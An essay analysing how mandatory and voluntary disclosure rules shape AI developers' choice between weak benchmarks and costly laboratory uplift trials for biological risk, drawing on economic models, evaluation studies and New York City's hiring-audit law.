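Requiring firms to publish every test result can discourage them from testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In their model, sellers always test and disclose when disclosure is voluntary, but may not when it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers may suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, and the seller can dispel that suspicion only by testing and publishing. If the law requires sellers to publish every result and buyers trust them to comply, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, so they no longer hold its silence against it.

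Polinsky and Shavell worked out how much this reduces the incentive to test. In their model a firm can pay to learn $h$, the harm that its product will cause on average. Let $\pi(h)$ be the firm's profit when buyers expect harm $h$. If the firm must publish, learning $h$ is worth

$$E[\pi(h)]-\pi(E[h])$$

the difference between its average profit when it knows $h$ and its profit when everyone assumes the average. If the firm may stay silent, learning $h$ is worth

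$$\int_0^{H}\left[\pi(h)-\pi(H)\right]f(h)\,dh$$

where $f(h)$ is the probability density of $h$ and $H$ is the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. This is always the larger amount, for two reasons. A firm with bad news can hide it and earn $\pi(H)$. And a firm that has not tested earns less than it would under a mandate, because buyers suspect that it is hiding something.

A mandate therefore stops some firms from testing, but in this model a firm still profits from a test that is cheap enough, because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and buyers hear about more of the products that turn out to be safe.

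That advantage seems smaller for catastrophic risks from AI. Under voluntary disclosure, developers publish only the favourable results of the extra tests, while the reporting laws exist mainly to make unfavourable results public. The best argument for letting developers withhold results is that a developer that finds a hazard can fix it, even if the public never hears about it.

The closest parallel to an AI reporting law may be the rules on drug trials. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) cites a review of antidepressants in which 36 of the 37 trials the US drug regulator viewed as positive had been published, compared with 3 of the 36 it viewed as negative or questionable. In the paper's model, a company's drug is as good as a rival's with probability $q$. A trial costs $K$ and reveals the truth with probability $x$; otherwise it is inconclusive.

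Suppose doctors are what Dahm and colleagues call naive, meaning that they do not wonder about trials they have not heard of. Let $\Pi(q)$ be the company's profit when doctors put the probability at $q$. If the company can hide bad results, it will run the trial when

$$K<xq\left[\Pi(1)-\Pi(q)\right]$$

Now suppose the law requires companies to register every trial in advance and provides a public database for results. Doctors can then see that a trial took place, and they take a missing result to be a bad one. The condition becomes

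$$K<xq\left[\Pi(1)-\Pi(q)\right]-x(1-q)\left[\Pi(q)-\Pi(0)\right]$$

The added term is the expected loss when a bad result comes to light. If it is large enough, the company will refuse even a free trial. In this model, the company will run trials only if each improvement in a drug's reputation adds more profit than the last (increasing returns to quality). Dahm and colleagues think drug markets are like this because, in one study, the top tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the total value.

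They give qualified support to combining a compulsory registry with a results database. This combination mostly deters trials of drugs about which there was little doubt, so society loses the least useful trials. The result would reverse if doctors were so sceptical that they expected every company to run a trial and treated a missing result as a failure. A company that did not test would then look as bad as one whose drug had failed, and a voluntary database with no registry would encourage more trials than having no rules.

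### A worked example of the decision to test

Invented numbers can again illustrate an AI developer's choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hazard. The developer loses 2 by running a test, which never misses a hazard or raises a false alarm. It gains 5 from a clean report. It gains 8 from learning about a hazard, because it can then fix the hazard or add safeguards, but loses 50 by publishing it. Readers cannot judge how powerful a test was or whether a silent developer ran one, so the developer loses nothing by staying silent.

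If the developer may withhold bad results, the test is worth

$$0.8\times5+0.2\times8-2=3.6$$

If it must publish them, the test is worth

$$0.8\times5+0.2\times(8-50)-2=-6.4$$

The developer will test in the first case but not in the second. Making the test free would not change the second decision, because the value would still be −4.4. A mandate would leave the developer knowing no more about the hazard than the public does.

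A legislature could respond by fining developers that do not test. With a penalty of 10, testing costs the developer 6.4 and not testing costs it 10, so it tests. But suppose it can also choose a weak test, which costs the same but catches only a tenth of hazards. The chance that this test finds one is 2%, so its value under a duty to publish is

$$0.98\times5+0.02\times(8-50)-2=2.06$$

| | May withhold bad results | Must publish | Must publish, with a penalty of 10 for not testing |
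|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Weak test | 3.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Strong test | 3.60 | −6.40 | −6.40 |

If the developer must publish its results, it prefers the weak test, with or without the penalty. The penalty makes a difference only if no weak test is available or the regulator refuses to accept one. If the developer may withhold bad results, it slightly prefers the strong test, because finding a hazard is worth more to it than a clean report. But this preference disappears if the strong test costs 0.54 more than the weak one, and a laboratory trial costs far more than a set of multiple-choice questions.

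A clean result on the weak test lowers the probability of a hazard only from 20% to 18.4%, but the developer still gets the full 5 points because readers treat the result like a clean result from a strong test. The developer can benefit this way because a benchmark that cannot detect a hazard produces a pass. In the drug-trial model, a trial that fails to detect the truth is inconclusive, and the company cannot present it as a success.

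### What readers and regulators can tell about a test

The assumption that readers cannot judge a test's power is fairly realistic. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, written by developers and outside evaluators, on how fully they explained the context of their tests. Scores ran from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The reports averaged 1.15 for describing the evaluation procedure, but only 0.56 for its assumptions, 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. A reader who does not know how much time and access the testers had cannot easily tell whether a model lacked an ability or the testers gave up too early. The scores measure the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and all 20 reports predate California's SB 53.

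Better-informed readers would not be enough to make the developer prefer the strong test. If readers understood the weak test and gave credit in proportion to how much it lowered the probability of a hazard, its value to the developer under a duty to publish would fall from 2.06 to −2.44. That is still higher than the strong test's −6.4, because the developer loses so much by publishing a hazard.

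The loss of 50 from publishing a hazard is therefore the most important figure in the example. A clean result on the strong test lowers the probability of a hazard from 20% to zero, while a bad result raises it to 100%, a change four times as large. If the public reacted in proportion, the developer would lose 20 by publishing a hazard. The strong test's expected public gain and loss would then cancel out, leaving an expected private benefit of 1.6 against a cost of 2. If readers also understood the tests, the strong test would be worth −0.4 and the weak one −1.84, so even a small penalty for not testing would get the developer to run the strong test.

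It is uncertain whether the public would overreact in this way. SB 53 does not forbid a company from releasing a model after a worrying result, and a developer that reported a hazard along with a convincing fix might lose much less than 50. But one more reassuring system card probably brings in few customers, while a finding that a model could help someone make a virus would be front-page news.

A regulator could also decide which tests count. If it treated the weak test as no test and imposed the 10-point penalty, that test would be worth −7.94 to the developer, who would switch to the strong one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) recommends something similar for markets in which sellers choose what information to produce. It predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate such markets, and finds that a planner could make the certificates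 more informative by raising the standard for certification. In the worked example, however, a more powerful test is always worth less to the developer, so the developer would choose the weakest test that the regulator accepted.

Regulators need detailed knowledge to set that minimum. Polinsky and Shavell point to American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. If regulators leave such gaps for bicycles and mattresses, they are likely to leave larger ones for general-purpose AI models.

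The other assumption about readers, that they cannot tell whether a silent developer has tested, is only partly true of AI. Large developers cannot stay completely silent because SB 53 requires them to publish transparency reports, but they can still report a benchmark score without saying whether they also ran a laboratory trial. In practice, a developer is therefore more often choosing between a weak test and a strong one than deciding whether to test at all.

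A duty to publish bad results also works only if the state can discover them. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it sometimes can, because it can do things that private auditors cannot, such as compel testimony under oath. Where enforcement is weak, a developer has less reason to avoid a strong test, because it can run one and hide a bad result.

### Developers' own need for good tests

The example gives the developer only 8 points for learning about a hazard. Many developers would probably value that knowledge more, because they have to decide which safeguards to build, whether to release a model and whether their own staff can use it safely. A multiple-choice score is a poor basis for any of these decisions.

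Under a duty to publish, a developer with no other test available will run the strong one if learning about a hazard is worth more than 40. If a weak test is also available, the developer will prefer it until that value passes 55, which is the 50 it loses by publishing a hazard plus the 5 it would have gained from a clean report. Between 40 and 55, a developer that would otherwise run the strong test therefore chooses a weak one that will probably miss the hazard.

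A developer might run both tests but name only WMDP in the framework that determines what it must report under SB 53. It would then have good information for its own decisions, while the public would see only the benchmark score. Developers' need for informative tests is a good reason to expect that they will run some, but not that they will include those tests in the report.

The economic models also leave out other testers. Outside researchers and rivals can test a model once it is on sale, and a hazard they find may embarrass the developer more than one it disclosed itself. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) finds that relying on competitors' tests works well in industries with a moderate number of competitors, each with a strong brand and a high-quality product. Frontier AI arguably fits that description. In the paper, though, competitors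 test because they can get an offending product blocked from sale, and the American state laws set no safety standard that a rival's model could fail. Competitors also cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally.

### Liability for knowing and for not looking

Lawsuits can give a developer another reason to avoid finding hazards, because a written test result may later become evidence that the company knew about a danger. Polinsky and Shavell mention litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which failure to disclose a risk was an issue. They note that some observers think such liability discourages firms from investigating.

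In the worked example, suppose the developer may withhold bad results, but finding and hiding a hazard raises its expected legal costs by $D$. The strong test is then worth $3.6-0.2D$, which is negative if $D$ is above 18. The weak test seldom finds a hazard to hide and is worth $3.06-0.02D$. The developer prefers the weak test whenever $D$ is above 3, so even a modest expected legal cost is enough to change its choice.

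SB 53 bans misleading statements but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, which may have a similar effect. A company that has run only WMDP can sincerely say that it has seen no evidence of danger. It would have much more trouble claiming good faith if it had also run a laboratory trial, seen novices succeed with the model's help and left this out of its report. The requirement that a statement be reasonable limits the advantage of ignorance, but how much will depend on what courts expect a reasonable developer to test.

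The threat of lawsuits for withholding bad news can also change how people interpret silence. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) presents a model in which this threat leads public companies to disclose less good news, though a stricter legal environment may still be an efficient way to get information to investors. As the title suggests, silence can be reassuring if a firm with something to hide would expect to be sued. This would be dangerous for AI if courts punished developers for hiding results but not for skipping tests, because readers might then be reassured by the silence of a developer that had never run the test.

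Polinsky and Shavell find that the effect of a duty to publish test results depends on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it was careless in making the product. Firms in their model take enough care to avoid liability, so a duty to publish discourages testing just as it does without liability. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm however careful it was. Buyers expect compensation and do not need to know the risk, so a duty to publish makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to test, because the harm affects its own costs.

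The strict-liability result is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. It assumes that the firm compensates everyone harmed and that those people are its customers. The damages from an engineered virus could easily exceed the developer's total assets, and most victims would never have bought anything from it. Those victims would have good reason to want the test results beforehand.

Courts could also hold developers liable for the hazards they miss. Suppose each missed hazard costs the developer $L$ in expected damages, and running a weak test is no defence. Under a duty to publish, not testing is then worth $-0.2L$. The weak test misses nine hazards in ten, so it is worth $2.06-0.18L$, while the strong test is still worth −6.4. The developer will choose the strong test once $L$ is above 47. Unlike a flat penalty for not testing, this liability grows with the number of hazards a test would miss,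 so it gives developers a reason to choose a more powerful test.

The required damages are large, however. If only one missed hazard in ten led to a successful lawsuit, the developer would have to expect damages of 470 from that lawsuit, more than nine times the cost of publishing the hazard. If courts accepted any commonly used benchmark as reasonable care, the weak test would keep its value of 2.06 however high the damages were.

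## Money, time and staff

A developer may rely on a benchmark without wishing to mislead anyone. Informative tests of biological misuse take money, months of work and people with unusual skills, and a company preparing a release may be short of any of these. Money is probably the smallest obstacle for a large developer.

### What the tests cost

Tests of biological misuse range from question sets that a computer can mark to laboratory experiments with people. The nonprofit METR (2026) gives costs for two benchmarks and for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which its staff helped run. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study that Amazon ran on an unreleased model, in which novices wrote attack plans but did not act on them.

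| Test | Example | Cost or scale | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public multiple-choice questions | LAB-Bench | $2.9 million to create | Whether the model knows published biology and can do short written tasks |
| Private questions written by experts | Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million to create | Whether the model matches specialists at written troubleshooting |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists trying to get dangerous help from a model | Mostly the specialists' time | Whether the model can give such help at all |
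| Planning study | Amazon's study of four weapon types | 527 novices, 67 experts | Whether AI improves novices' written plans |
| Laboratory trial | The trial by Hong and colleagues | $1.9 million, 153 novices, eight weeks | Whether AI helps novices do the practical work |

The trial cost less than LAB-Bench, but somebody else has already created LAB-Bench, so the developer of a new model pays only for the computing. If 20 models are tested on it before it becomes too easy, the cost of creating it works out at $145,000 per model. METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed too, so adding another model to a trial is straightforward. It also says models beat most benchmarks within months, which leaves less time to spread the cost of creating them.

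For a company at California's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1.9 million is about 0.4% of annual revenue. It is also nearly twice the largest fine that SB 53 allows for a single violation, so avoiding the fine would not by itself justify paying for a trial.

The answers to private questions are less likely to be in a model's training data. People can also find published answers. Some participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* came across LAB-Bench questions online, and the researchers had to ask them not to look at the answers.

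Expert red-teaming can prove that a model can give dangerous help, but as Gupta and colleagues point out, it cannot by itself show whether novices in general would do better with the model than with public tools. If the experts find nothing, the model may be harmless, or the experts may have run out of time or ideas.

Amazon's planning study included a comparison group. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants. Some wrote a plan with a search engine, some wrote one with the model, and others wrote one without the model, then revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts assessed each plan four to six times without knowing which plans had AI assistance.

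The experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology work as expert-level or better, above Amazon's threshold of 10%. Work on the other three weapon types also exceeded the threshold. But when Gupta and colleagues compared plans written with and without the model, they found what they call material uplift only for radiological weapons. A test of the quality of the model's instructions alone would have given cause for concern about all four types.

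The definition of material uplift was demanding, however. The improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appear in both new and revised plans. The model improved some operational aspects of revised chemical plans, but not by enough to meet this definition. Amazon's staff helped set the criteria, so a developer that pays for an expensive test can still influence what counts as a bad result.

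### What happened in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with practical biology. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. Most of the 153 participants in this trial were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

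The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The success rate on the full sequence was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, so they had far fewer successes to compare than they expected.

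Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 10% chance that AI tripled novices' odds, and otherwise expected no effect. That reader should lower the estimate to about 3% after seeing no significant result. If the reader had instead given a 10% chance to a doubling, the estimate should fall only to about 7%. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 900 participants, nearly six times as many as this one had.

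There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks in a model chosen after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

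The same generation of models looked much more helpful on written questions. OpenAI's o3, which participants in the laboratory trial could use, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from model families that the laboratory trial also used. The first two rows below are average scores from that study, and the last two are success rates from the laboratory trial.

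| | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Novices with AI beat experts on the virology test, where the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten novices answered the question sets, although each answered many questions. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests the novices did not know when to trust the models.

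The laboratory trial may have understated what AI can do for the same reason. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models, although a photograph of sick cells might have been a good way to ask for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. However, participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, as a real attacker would, so their success rates do not show an attacker's chances of success.

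The trial's result changed informed opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%.

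Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, the median estimate would be 0.7%. The trial was fairly informative, because a different result would have raised the median instead.

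### Bad advice and old models

One explanation for the gap between the written test and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Another is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked for evidence of bad advice in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

They focused on the DNA assembly task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

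But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, including four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, 12 of whom (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the rest might have failed in the laboratory even with a workable plan. People who recognised bad advice may also have been better at the practical work.

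If bad advice explains much of the result, the result will go out of date as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and the reanalysis appeared that November, more than 14 months after the last session.

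Newer models still struggle to plan a complete experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an automated benchmark published in October, tests whether models can design DNA assembly experiments and write protocols for them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the protocol tasks. Its failed plans were often nearly correct but contained an error that an experienced biologist would have caught. Missing basic knowledge was seldom the cause.

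An automated test can be much more informative than a set of factual questions. Benchmarks on which o3 outscored virologists gave little indication that models would lead novices to the wrong DNA fragments, though a computer could have checked that step cheaply. A laboratory trial can show benchmark designers which steps to test, and developers can then run the improved benchmark on every new model. But someone has to run the trial first and repeat it often enough to notice when novices start failing at different steps.

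### The weeks before a release

Under the American state laws, a large developer's report is due when it deploys a new frontier model, and a trial still under way on that date has no results to report. According to METR, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. The laboratory sessions in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants took much longer.

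Waiting can also cost more than the trial. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $500 million and a new model would increase that by 10%. Each week of delay would then cost nearly $1 million in revenue, so an eight-week delay would cost $7.7 million, about four times the price of the trial. For a company with ten times the revenue, the trial would cost the same but the delay would cost ten times as much.

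A developer could avoid the delay by starting a trial on an unfinished version of the model. But later training may make the model more capable, and the developer would have to argue that the results still applied. An automated benchmark avoids this problem, because the developer can rerun it on the final version overnight. Developers with less time before release have to rely more on tests that already exist.

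Outside evaluators face the same deadline and usually start later. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators generally get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest assessments exceeded 20 business days, but 20 days is about half the time novices spent in the laboratory.

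Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and repeat them. Those with only a few days will mostly run tests they already have. Hiring an outside evaluator therefore does not necessarily produce a more informative test, even if the evaluator has no reason to please the developer.

Outside evaluators are also limited by the kind of access they get. Often they can only send the model questions and read its answers (black-box access). Charnock and colleagues say that deeper access, for example to the model's internal calculations or to a version that evaluators can train further, can uncover dangerous abilities that questions alone would miss. Evaluators who have to wait for the public version are even worse off, because its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of queries may leave them with too few results to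 draw a conclusion.

The EU's code of practice calls for evaluators to get "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. The middle level, which they suggest for a model with a significant jump in capability, includes partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. The highest includes full access and the ability to train the model further. Many evaluators of new flagship models still get something close to the lowest level.

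Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and the developer's staff have to supervise the work in what is probably their busiest month. Charnock and colleagues think that secure connections, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person could solve most of these problems. These measures would take time to set up, so a developer would have to arrange them well before the model was finished.

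### The shortage of evaluators

METR thinks a shortage of skilled people, especially people who can organise complicated studies, is a greater barrier to laboratory trials than money. The 2025 trial needed four people working full-time for over a year. METR expects later trials to be quicker because the team has learned how to run one. But it also wants to test whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons, and those trials would be harder to staff and score. METR's staff worked on the 2025 trial and want more trials, so they have an interest in making them seem affordable, but they are also among the few people who know what a trial involves.

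Planning studies also need specialists. Amazon's 67 experts included people with doctorates in weapons-related sciences and people with long careers in intelligence or law enforcement. Gupta and colleagues list the cost of expert assessment as a limitation of the study and suggest that AI could do the first round of marking, with experts checking the scores. This would be cheaper, but they warn that it could introduce systematic errors unless somebody first compared the AI's marks with those of human experts.

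New laws, such as Illinois's annual audit requirement, are adding to the demand for these people. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Brundage and colleagues say the number of auditors has to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, and suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary expertise form consortia. They set out four levels of assurance for audits and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice; the top two are not yet feasible.

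If paperwork audits increase faster than the supply of evaluators, they could take people away from trials, which is the competition for effort described in the multitask model. But an auditor who checks that a company ran its promised benchmark does not need to know how to grow cells, so regulators could limit this loss by keeping the two jobs separate.

### Repeated runs and smaller developers

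Automated tests can be expensive too, particularly agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a long task with tools. A model may fail a task once and succeed on the next attempt, so testers need several attempts to measure what it can do. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the protocol tasks, but with ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 (72%) at least once.

To test 50 tasks ten times with each of four sets of tools, a developer would have to pay for 2,000 runs instead of 50, and each run could involve hours of computing. A developer that can afford only one attempt per task would report something close to the lower figure. Neither figure is wrong, but the cheaper one makes the model look less dangerous. The higher figure may overstate the danger to the public, because an attacker with ten plans would still have to recognise the good one.

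Evaluations like these take as much money and as many staff at a small company as at a large one. For a developer with $10 million in annual revenue, a $1.9 million trial would use up 19% of it. Four people might be a start-up's entire safety staff but only a small part of a large company's. California's revenue threshold spares small developers this expense, but the public does not get their test results. The EU has no such threshold, so a start-up that had raised enough money to train a very large model would have to comply even if it had little revenue.

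Small developers are therefore especially likely to choose public benchmarks. Sharing a trial would help them, because adding a model to a trial costs relatively little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders of the 2025 trial, and METR suggests that AI companies pool money for more trials.

### Cheap tests as a first screen

Many developers would reply that a cheap test is a sensible place to start. Doctors do not give every patient a scan, and a developer need not run a trial on a model that cannot answer basic questions about virology. If the screen costs $c$, the follow-up costs $F$ and a proportion $p$ of models need the follow-up, the average cost per model is

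$$c+pF$$

If a screen of written questions costs $10,000, a trial costs $1.9 million and one model in 20 needs the trial, the average cost is $105,000 per model. This is much less than the cost of running the trial on every model, and little information is lost if a model that fails the written questions really is unable to help.

The saving disappears when nearly every model crosses the threshold. METR says companies could once point to models scoring below experts to help rule out danger, but leading models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. With $p$ close to 1, the average cost is $1.91 million, slightly more than running the trial on every model without a screen. A developer that still runs only the screen is no longer using it to decide which models need the trial.

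Some developers do run further tests. Anthropic ran small studies of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 helped novices plan to acquire biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that these studies found a notable benefit, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. After its radiological result, Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, and the protected model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

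These follow-ups all tested written plans rather than practical laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive, so they share one of the main weaknesses of the benchmarks. The 2025 laboratory trial tested several companies' models together after most of the models were on sale, and no company delayed a release for it.

A developer can also respond to a worrying screening result by adding safeguards without further testing. This is quicker than running a trial and errs on the side of caution, and METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. However, this approach helps only if the safeguards are effective. In the study of written biology tasks, 89.6% of the novices with AI did not mention difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards, but it gives little reason to think they were a serious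 obstacle.

METR proposes that companies keep using benchmarks for each release and run laboratory trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still mean what people think they mean. A company could then tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial gave a bad result. METR accepts that this makes sense only if the company can reverse its decision and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Open-weight models such as Beam, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, do not meet the first condition, because anyone can download their weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

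## When the law fixes the figure: hiring audits and self-driving cars

A government can take the choice of test away from companies by naming the measure in its rules. New York City has done this for software that screens job applicants, and California did it for self-driving cars during road testing. Under both sets of rules, companies still supplied the data and often decided which cases counted.

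### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 took effect in New York City in July 2023. It applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among candidates for a job or promotion. Every year, they must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex, and must post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

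For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is

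$$\frac{0.4}{0.5}=0.8$$

and the ratio for men is 1. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice may be discriminating against a group, even unintentionally. Employment lawyers call this the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced one woman fewer, the ratio would have been 0.78.

The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. An employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio, for instance because the tool measures something the job requires, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose a lawsuit. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies with it by publishing that figure, though the employer may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

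Many tools score candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can underestimate bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 16 men and four women, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the most common auditors under the law.

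The rules also don't specify which decision the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that an audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. An employer could therefore publish a good ratio for its software even if its recruiters then rejected most of the women the software had advanced.

### Employers that published nothing

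In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University looked for hiring audits posted by 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about jobs in shops or warehouses.

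The data cannot show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one be covered, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output. Each employer makes that judgement itself and does not have to explain it to anyone.

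Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit is not evidence that the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. It may also have had an audit done and decided not to publish it. Unlike the buyers in Grossman's apple example, job applicants cannot assume the worst when an employer publishes nothing, because they do not know whether it has a tool to audit.

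Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Dropping the tools is a legal way to avoid the audit, but it reduces discrimination only if the people who replace the software are less biased.

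The best evidence of deliberate withholding comes from auditors. In interviews for a companion study, several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas before the search began, though this may have been because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

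These findings fit the theory that employers publish good audits and hide bad ones, but Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues fits the theory less well, since 53% of its audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit reports many ratios, so most could still be high, and some of the low ones will be due to chance. If two groups, each with 50 applicants, had the same 50% chance of selection, one group's ratio would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. Still, many employers and vendors evidently published figures that could attract a lawyer's attention.

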